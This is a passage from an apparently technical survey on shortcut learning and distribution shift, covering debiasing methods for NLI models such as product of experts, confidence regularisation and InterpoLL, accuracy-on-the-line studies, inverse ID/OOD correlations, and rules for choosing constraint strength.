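Suppose a cue appears in 80% of "yes" examples and 20% of "no" examples. Seeing the cue multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. If the content alone gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the cue raises it to 63% and changes the best answer from "no" to "yes". On such inputs, a model that uses the cue is right 63% of the time, and a model that ignores it is right 37% of the time. If the pattern reverses after training, so that the cue appears in 20% of "yes" examples and 80% of "no" examples, the model that uses the cue is right only 10% of the time, and the model that ignores it is right 90% of the time.

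If the content alone makes "yes" 99% likely, a missing cue lowers this only to 96%, so the model that uses the cue and the one that doesn't both answer "yes". The loss in in-distribution accuracy therefore comes from inputs whose content leaves the answer in doubt. A model that understands the content better should lose less accuracy.

### Training alongside a biased model

Developers who know the shortcut can build a deliberately biased model that uses nothing else. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train such a model first and then train the main model in combination with it. For each label $j$, their simplest version, a product of experts, multiplies the main model's probability $p_j$ by the biased model's probability $b_j$ and rescales:

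$$\hat p_j=\frac{p_j\,b_j}{\sum_k p_k\,b_k}.$$

Training computes the loss from $\hat p$ but changes only the main model, which then works alone in use.

Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. The example has many shared words, so the biased model gives 0.8 to "implied" and 0.1 to each of the others. The combined probabilities are then also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The training signal on the correct label's score is one minus that label's combined probability. The signal is 0.2 if "implied" is correct and 0.9 if "contradicted" is correct, compared with 0.67 for either label in ordinary training. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

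The formula relies on the same independence assumption as before. Clark and colleagues violated this assumption in an artificial dataset, where a second cue revealed when the shortcut was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model and gave the shortcut's label a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given about 33%. A variant called learned-mixin, which learns how much weight to give the biased model on each example, gave 34.5%. But it can learn to give the biased model no weight, in which case the main model learns the shortcut. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this, but chose the penalty's weight using the OOD test set, which favours their results for that version.

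### Softening the training target

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted the main model to keep learning from examples that the shortcut solves. Their method, confidence regularisation, first trains an ordinary model as a teacher. Let $\hat p_j$ now be the teacher's probability for label $j$, and let the bias weight $\beta$ be the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. The main model's training target is

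$$S_j=\frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

If the teacher outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the bias weight is 0.8, raising each number to the power 0.2 gives about (0.979, 0.549, 0.549), and dividing by the sum gives a target of (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). With a bias weight of 0.1, the target would be (0.87, 0.06, 0.06). The most likely label is the same either way, so the main model still learns the answer but learns to be less confident when the shortcut alone would have given it.

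Utama and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, averaging over five runs. The last column applies the break-even formula, with HANS as the shifted data:

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Break-even share of HANS-like inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% | – |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0% | 64.9% | 7% |
| Product of experts | 82.8% | 69.2% | 16% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% | 0% |

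Confidence regularisation raises HANS accuracy by 8.0 points in these figures (7 in the paper's summary) without reducing MNLI accuracy. The product of experts gains as much on HANS but loses 1.5 points on MNLI. When Utama and colleagues added the biased model back after training, MNLI accuracy returned to its ordinary level and HANS accuracy fell back, so the lost in-distribution accuracy came from giving up the shortcut.

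Pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise make up only 0.6% of MNLI's training set. If the test set is similar, a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 1.5 points of accuracy. Much of the loss must therefore come from pairs with partial overlap, a cue the biased model also uses.

Part of the gain from confidence regularisation has little to do with shortcuts. Training on the teacher's outputs without softening them raised the HANS score by 3.3 points to 64.4%, out of the full method's 8.0-point gain.

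The method did reduce ID accuracy on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Almost 80% of QQP's training examples can be solved from shared words alone, and the biased model was very confident and correct on 53% of them, so softening the training targets left few clear ones. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 85.0% on duplicates and from 92.5% to 91.5% on non-duplicates. The product of experts lowered accuracy on duplicates to 80.8%.

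The OOD test for this task, PAWS, consists of pairs of questions with nearly the same words. The product of experts raised accuracy on its non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9% but lowered accuracy on its duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%. At least part of this change is a general shift towards answering "different", rather than an improvement in telling duplicates from non-duplicates. Confidence regularisation changed accuracy much less, to 19.8% on non-duplicates and 91.0% on duplicates.

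### Larger language models

Models with billions of weights still use the shared-words shortcut after ordinary fine-tuning. Two groups fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on part of MNLI, and their models scored 69.4% and 69.6% on HANS, only about 8 points above BERT.

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, change the training data instead of the loss. They require each value of a misleading cue to occur about equally often with every answer, so that the cue no longer helps predict the answer. If negation words occur mostly in negative reviews, the language model rewrites some positive reviews to include a negation, for example by changing "remembering" to "cannot forget". They then fine-tune as usual on the balanced data.

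Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, use a regulariser based on two written instructions. One describes the right way to do the task and the other describes the shortcut. The training loss is

$$L_0+\lambda\,(L_+-\gamma L_-),$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary loss, $L_+$ is the loss when the good instruction precedes the example, and $L_-$ is the loss when the misleading one does. The minus sign discourages the model from reaching the right answer by following the shortcut. Neither instruction appears at test time.

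| Method | Model | MNLI | HANS | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data (Sun) | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3% to 83.8% | 69.4% to 72.3% | 15% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% to 75.7% | 65.5% to 67.0% | 25% |
| Two instructions (Gao) | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% to 91.5% | 69.6% to 73.1% | 12.5% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% to 92.9% | 72.2% to 74.7% | 0% |

The two groups' MNLI scores may not be comparable, because Gao and colleagues merge "contradicted" and "neither" into one label when they test on HANS and may have done the same for MNLI. The in-distribution losses are about half a point in three rows. A loss of that size is not much larger than the variation between runs in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but both of their models also lost about half a point on QQP, so the loss is probably real. On PAWS, Llama gained 3.1 points and Gemma gained 3.4.

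The gains on HANS are smaller than BERT's, and most of the errors remain. With the two instructions, Llama's accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow rose from 39.2% to 47.5%, still below chance. Its accuracy on the other pairs fell only from 99.9% to 98.7%, so the improvement wasn't just a shift towards answering "doesn't follow".

Removing a shortcut can also improve ID accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on invented medical cases, some of which included an early suggested diagnosis that was right 70% of the time. Their method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2% when the suggestion was misleading, and from 65.8% to 68.2% when there was none. Ordinary training on the same three versions of each example reached 40.9% with misleading suggestions and 68.1% with none, so the extra versions account for about half of the first gain and almost all of the second. *Mitigating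 Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) also reports gains on both ID and OOD reasoning tasks, using models with about 3 billion weights and only 100 training examples.

Matton and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged. A second model edits each test input to produce one version for each possible value of the shortcut, and the method averages the trained model's predictions on these versions. In the earlier example, the predictions are 63% with the cue and 10% without it. Their average is 36%, which is slightly above the correct 30% but gives the same answer. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an equal-weight average ranks inputs in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. In their tests, a version that chooses between equal and estimated weights often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning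 on balanced data. Each input needs several edits and predictions, but a user can turn the method off where the shortcut is reliable.

### Must the developer know the shortcut?

Many of these methods require someone to name the shortcut in advance, which limits them to known problems. Training data alone can't always identify it. Gao and colleagues show this by giving a model two numbers, $y-2$ and $y+2$, and training it to output $y$. Adding 2 to the first number and subtracting 2 from the second both fit every example. But given 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama followed the first rule in 65.3% of tests and the second in 34.7%. Instructions stating which number matters raised accuracy to at least 96% for either rule. Automatic methods therefore have to replace the developer's knowledge with some assumption about what shortcuts look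 like.

Researchers often assume that shortcuts are easy to learn. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a weak model in the ordinary way, lets it pick up whatever shortcuts it finds, and uses it as the biased model in a product of experts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares this method with ones that use prior knowledge of the shortcut, all on BERT. Without that knowledge, the weak-model method matched a product of experts built for the known shortcut on MNLI, at 83.8%, and scored higher on HANS, at 71.8% against 69.7%.

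Their own method, InterpoLL, treats the examples that a small model gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut. When training on any other example, it mixes in up to half of the internal representation of an exception with the same label, which weakens the shortcut's signal. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.6% and HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, so the break-even share was only 2%. On a dataset of abusive tweets, average accuracy fell further, from 81.3% to 78.8%, while accuracy on the exceptions rose from 35.6% to 61.2%.

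A weak model also gets mislabelled and difficult examples wrong, so these methods may emphasise errors in the data. Korakakis and colleagues tested this by changing 5% of the labels. Accuracy on MNLI fell to 64.8% with InterpoLL and to 41.8% with ordinary training. So few wrong labels would not normally lower accuracy that much, which makes the test hard to interpret.

Another assumption is that shortcut words are the ones that influence a prediction most. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) hides the most influential words and penalises the model when its prediction changes. This raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 68.6% with no loss on MNLI. But influential words may also carry the meaning, as "excellent" does in a film review. Li and colleagues therefore hide words more often in examples that are easy for a biased model. Hiding them in every example gave lower accuracy on both tests.

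*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a model uses a suspected shortcut. A language model proposes patterns as short computer expressions, and statistical tests keep those associated with a label. Another language model then edits examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's prediction changes, it was using the pattern. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT used nine and the related model RoBERTa used six. The one pattern that neither model used was among those most strongly associated with a label, so a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model relies on it.

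Using the confirmed patterns in a product of experts raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points and kept MNLI accuracy within 1.2 points of ordinary training. The gain is large partly because Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary BERT scored only about 52% on HANS, and debiasing raised this to 65%. Utama and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 61%, and confidence regularisation raised this to 69%. Ravuru and Srivastava's method can't find shortcuts that no simple expression captures, such as topic or style.

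Real text can contain several shortcuts at once. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) combined three or five simple biases in each test example. Three large language models did much worse on these examples than on the HANS dataset, and they did worst on examples with five biases. Existing debiasing methods generally helped, but accuracy with five biases remained poor.

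## Do more accurate models do better or worse under shift?

Most comparisons so far changed one thing about a network and measured the effect. Other researchers have tested hundreds or thousands of networks on the same pair of ID and OOD test sets. The networks that do best on the ID set often do best on the OOD set too. This seems to make a trade-off unlikely, but a comparison across many models doesn't show what happens when a developer strengthens one constraint in one model.

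### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with its ID accuracy on one axis and its OOD accuracy on the other. Both axes use the probit scale $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale the points often lay close to a rising straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains:

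| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs, collected in a similar way) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test images with fog added | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test images with random noise added | 0.44 |

Models usually score lower on shifted data than on in-distribution (ID) data. If the line relating the two accuracies on probit-scaled axes has a slope of 0.7 and passes through the origin, a model with 80% ID accuracy should score 72.2% on the shifted data, one with 90% should score 81.5%, and one with 95% should score 87.5%.

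Miller and colleagues also varied the size, regularisation, training time and training set of the CIFAR-10 models. These changes moved models along the line for CIFAR-10.2 without moving the line itself. For that shift, a regulariser strong enough to lower ID accuracy also lowers OOD accuracy, so there is no trade-off between the two.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues call a model effectively robust if it lies above the line. Let $\beta(x)$ be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is

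$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

A constraint can have a positive $\rho$ and still lower accuracy on both tests. Suppose an ordinary network scores 90% in distribution and 81.5% out of distribution, which is on the line above, and a constraint changes these to 88% and 81%. The line predicts 79.5% OOD accuracy for the constrained network, so $\rho$ is +1.5 points even though both scores fell. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy with the intervention minus the OOD accuracy without it. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained ImageNet networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

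Some later papers define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. That ratio doesn't remove the influence of ID accuracy. On the line above, it is 0.90 for the 80% model and 0.92 for the 95% model, though neither has any effective robustness in the original sense.

Models well above the line are rare. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) lists the known ways to get one, including removing some of a network's weights (pruning), training on distortions that resemble the expected shift, and pretraining on broader data followed by little or no fine-tuning. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) adds classifiers that learn what each class's inputs look like, instead of only learning to tell the classes apart. On some datasets, these were on the same line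 as ordinary classifiers and did better on both tests. On others, they were above the line, with equal or lower ID accuracy.

### How a rising line can contain a trade-off

Here are invented accuracies for three networks, each trained with a weak and a strong constraint:

| Network | Weak constraint: ID, OOD | Strong constraint: ID, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 80, 60 | 79, 62 |
| Medium | 85, 66 | 84, 68 |
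| Large | 90, 72 | 89, 74 |

Across the six models, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.95. Yet strengthening the constraint lowers every network's ID accuracy by one point and raises its OOD accuracy by two. The correlation comes from differences in model size, which affect both accuracies far more than the constraint does.

A large comparison of real models contains the same contrast. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more robust both to new kinds of image and to attacks. They take the second result as evidence against the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proposed. But that proposal concerns what happens when one network has to withstand attacks, and for this Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of models. They report OOD accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.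 Multiplying the two averages gives a rough OOD accuracy, shown in the last column:

| Change from ordinary supervised models | Clean accuracy | OOD share of clean accuracy | Approximate OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82% to 74% | 0.60 to 0.63 | 49% to 47% |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 81% to 84% | 0.58 to 0.73 | 47% to 61% |
| A long training recipe (600 passes through the data) | 79% to 80% | 0.52 to 0.31 | 41% to 25% |
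| Vision-language model without fine-tuning | 81% to 74% | 0.56 to 1.00 | 45% to 74% |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves OOD robustness, but the change from 0.60 to 0.63 isn't statistically significant, and the models probably got slightly fewer OOD images right. The four changes each go in a different direction, so no single line could have predicted them. The last change also uses much more varied training data, which a constraint can't supply.

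### Random noise breaks the line

The weakest fit in the first table, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, is for added random noise, the kind of shift in most tests of descent constraints. Miller and colleagues explain it with a model of two classes that have normally distributed features, with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has an ID accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

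If the added noise has covariance $c\Sigma$, proportional to the data's, it divides the fraction by $\sqrt{1+c}$ for every classifier, so they all stay on one line. Independent noise of variance $s$ on each feature adds $s\|\theta\|^2$ under the square root, which hurts classifiers with large weights more.

In the earlier example of two features with means 1 and 0.3 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1, the most accurate classifier scores 99.9% on clean inputs and 74.3% under noise of standard deviation 0.5. The best classifier for the noisy inputs, which a ridge penalty of the right size would produce, scores 92.2% on clean inputs and 85.8% on noisy ones. Miller and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 by adding noise with the same covariance as the images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

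Fridovich-Keil and colleagues come closer to varying one constraint in one model. They pruned between 50% and 95% of the weights in each of three architectures and, for each architecture, fitted a line relating accuracy on altered images to ID accuracy. When they brightened the test images, the average slopes were 0.9 to 1.0 for all three kinds of pruning. When they added random noise, ID accuracy explained little of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images for two kinds of pruning. For the third, the average slope was −1.16, so pruned networks that did better on clean images tended to do worse on noisy ones, though the average $R^2$ was only 0.47.

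### Inverse correlations on real data

Camelyon17, the collection of tumour slides from several hospitals, is another exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) saw similar patterns on several datasets in a large study of fine-tuned models, but reported no case where more accurate models did worse under shift.

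Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse under shift. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the Camelyon17 data, with ten seeds each. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They then repeated the procedure but trained 24 last layers together, penalising them for responding to the same features, which gave 24,000 more.

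Within nearly every pretrained network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The diverse models covered a wider range of accuracies than the ordinary ones, and their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. Stopping training early mildly constrains how closely a network fits the training data, so comparing the same network at different points in training is an appropriate way to judge the effect of a constraint.

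This happens because some features, like the shortcuts above, predict the label in training but lead to wrong predictions under the shift. In an earlier version of the paper, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove for a linear model that adding such a feature always lowers the ID loss but can raise the OOD loss.

They also show why others missed the pattern. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten pretrained networks together, the downward slopes vanished. The points instead formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The pretrained networks differ so much in OOD accuracy that pooling them hides the trend within each one, and fixing the training time removes the variation that produced the trend.

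Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. One contains abstracts of research papers, which a small BERT model learned to sort into 172 categories before being tested on abstracts from a different period. Another, Waterbirds, is artificial. Its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds and reversed the link between the two in the test set, so a trade-off there is unsurprising. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common inverse correlations are. They also note that the best methods on Camelyon17, which use extra knowledge of the task, beat all their models on both ID and OOD accuracy. The trade-off is therefore a property of the models they trained rather than a limit set by the data.

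### What an average over shifted data hides

A shifted test set can mix inputs on which more accurate models do better with inputs on which they do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for inputs on which they do worse. They selected a subset of a given size from the OOD examples to minimize the correlation between models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the subset. They used one group of models to choose the subset and another to measure the correlation.

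For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over the full test set but −0.60 over a subset with 77% of the images. In other datasets, the largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation contained about half of the online comments, between a quarter and two fifths of the tumour slides, and 6% of the sketches. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. It was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so the method used to select the subsets doesn't merely pick out hard or mislabelled images.

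Researchers found these subsets by searching for them, so their size doesn't show how often a real user would encounter one. A good control would be to run the same search on in-distribution test data. If it found equally large subsets there, the pattern would have less to do with shift. For chest X-rays, at least, the subset has some medical meaning, because the more accurate models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

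In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a test set can reveal harmful shortcuts only if models' accuracy on it lacks a strong positive correlation with their in-distribution accuracy, and that most popular test sets do show this correlation. If so, the correlation is common in the literature partly because of which test sets researchers chose. A developer can't use this argument to determine whether the shift in a particular application is the kind that makes shortcuts harmful.

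*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) suggests that whether the more accurate model does better under shift depends on the kind of shift, even for a fixed pair of models. It compared DistilBERT with a simple linear model at detecting fake news in a widely used collection of articles. DistilBERT was better on a random test split and marginally better on articles from a different period. On new topics, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 61%, against 95% for the linear model. The DistilBERT checkpoint chosen for the topic test had an F1 score of 0.9995 on validation data and 0.26 on the new topics.

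*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports a similar split for image classifiers. ID accuracy was usually the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images, but a weak and inconsistent one when the shift changed the classes.

### Does a gain on one shifted test carry over to another?

A constraint that raises accuracy on one OOD test by more than ID accuracy would predict might not do so on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied whether such gains carry over from one OOD test to another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models with 2.7 to 32 billion weights on up to 128 sentence pairs from MNLI or the similar dataset SNLI. During training, they repeatedly measured accuracy on the ID test and seven OOD tests.

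For each OOD test, they fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, then subtracted the prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy to get the residual. If the curve predicts 56% on HANS and the model scores 59%, the residual is +3 points. They then correlated the residuals of each pair of OOD tests. The residuals were positively correlated for some pairs but not for others, and the result for the same pair could change from one model to another. Neither larger models nor a different training set made the tests' results agree more.

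The plain accuracies show the problem too. These are averages over three runs after training on SNLI, where guessing gives 50%:

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT appears much more robust than the other model on SciTail but less robust on PAWS, so the conclusion depends on which dataset is used for testing.

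The residual correlations are less certain than the accuracies. OPT stays near chance on several tests, so its residuals there are mostly noise, which can produce correlations of either sign. Training on 128 examples is also unusual for a constrained method. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a constraint tuned on HANS will help with another shift.

### Choosing the strength of a constraint

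Developers usually choose settings by accuracy on held-out ID data. This works well when OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods they tested across seven datasets. They also argue that a method for OOD data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

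Where the trade-off is real, however, ID validation always chooses the weakest constraint on offer, because every increase in strength lowers the score it looks at. Teney and colleagues point out that studies which select this way can't discover a trade-off, since they throw away every model that would show one. The earlier TRADES results on CIFAR-10, with weights $w$ from 0.1 to 5, show how much depends on the rule:

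| Rule | $w$ chosen | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| Largest $w$ within 2 points of the best clean accuracy | 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| Highest overall accuracy if 30% of inputs are attacked | 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| Highest accuracy under attack | 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The last two rules need shifted validation data, which must come from a different shift than the one used for the final test. Developers can easily simulate an attack, but not a new hospital. The results of Boglioni and colleagues also make it doubtful that the best strength for one shift will suit the next. Using several shifts reduces this risk, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends multiple test domains for the same reason.

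Another option is to vary the strength of one shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) does this for data from several sources, where the link between source and label changes after training. Worst-group accuracy followed the strength of the shift closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.97 on three datasets, so a few measurements could predict the rest. ID performance didn't predict worst-group accuracy across five training runs, though only a very strong correlation would be detectable with so few runs. This kind of stress test covers only the shift the developer thought of.

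Some methods estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled inputs, which are easier to collect than labelled ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the data contain strong shortcuts, which is also when ID validation is least reliable.

The second rule in the table, which fixes the allowed ID loss in advance, needs no shifted data. The break-even formula gives a rough limit on this loss. If a share $s$ of inputs will be shifted and the constraint is expected to add $a$ points on them, the loss on ID inputs must stay below $sa/(1-s)$. With 5% shifted inputs and a gain of 10 points, the limit is about half a point.

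This rule assumes that a stronger constraint helps more, which ID data can't confirm. On the rising line with slope 0.7, dropping from 90% to 89% ID accuracy also lowers OOD accuracy by about a point. The gain $a$ is a guess unless someone measures it on shifted data. Small losses in accuracy are also hard to measure. If exactly one of two models is right on 4% of inputs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about 0.6 points with 1,000 validation examples and 0.2 points with 10,000. With the smaller set, a developer couldn't tell whether a constraint had stayed within a half-point limit.

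The two approaches can be combined by discarding settings that lose more ID accuracy than allowed, then choosing among the rest by their performance on a held-out shift. In the RoBERTa experiment with different values of $\alpha$, the ID losses were so small that a half-point limit would have ruled out no settings, and the choice would have depended entirely on the strength of the held-out noise.
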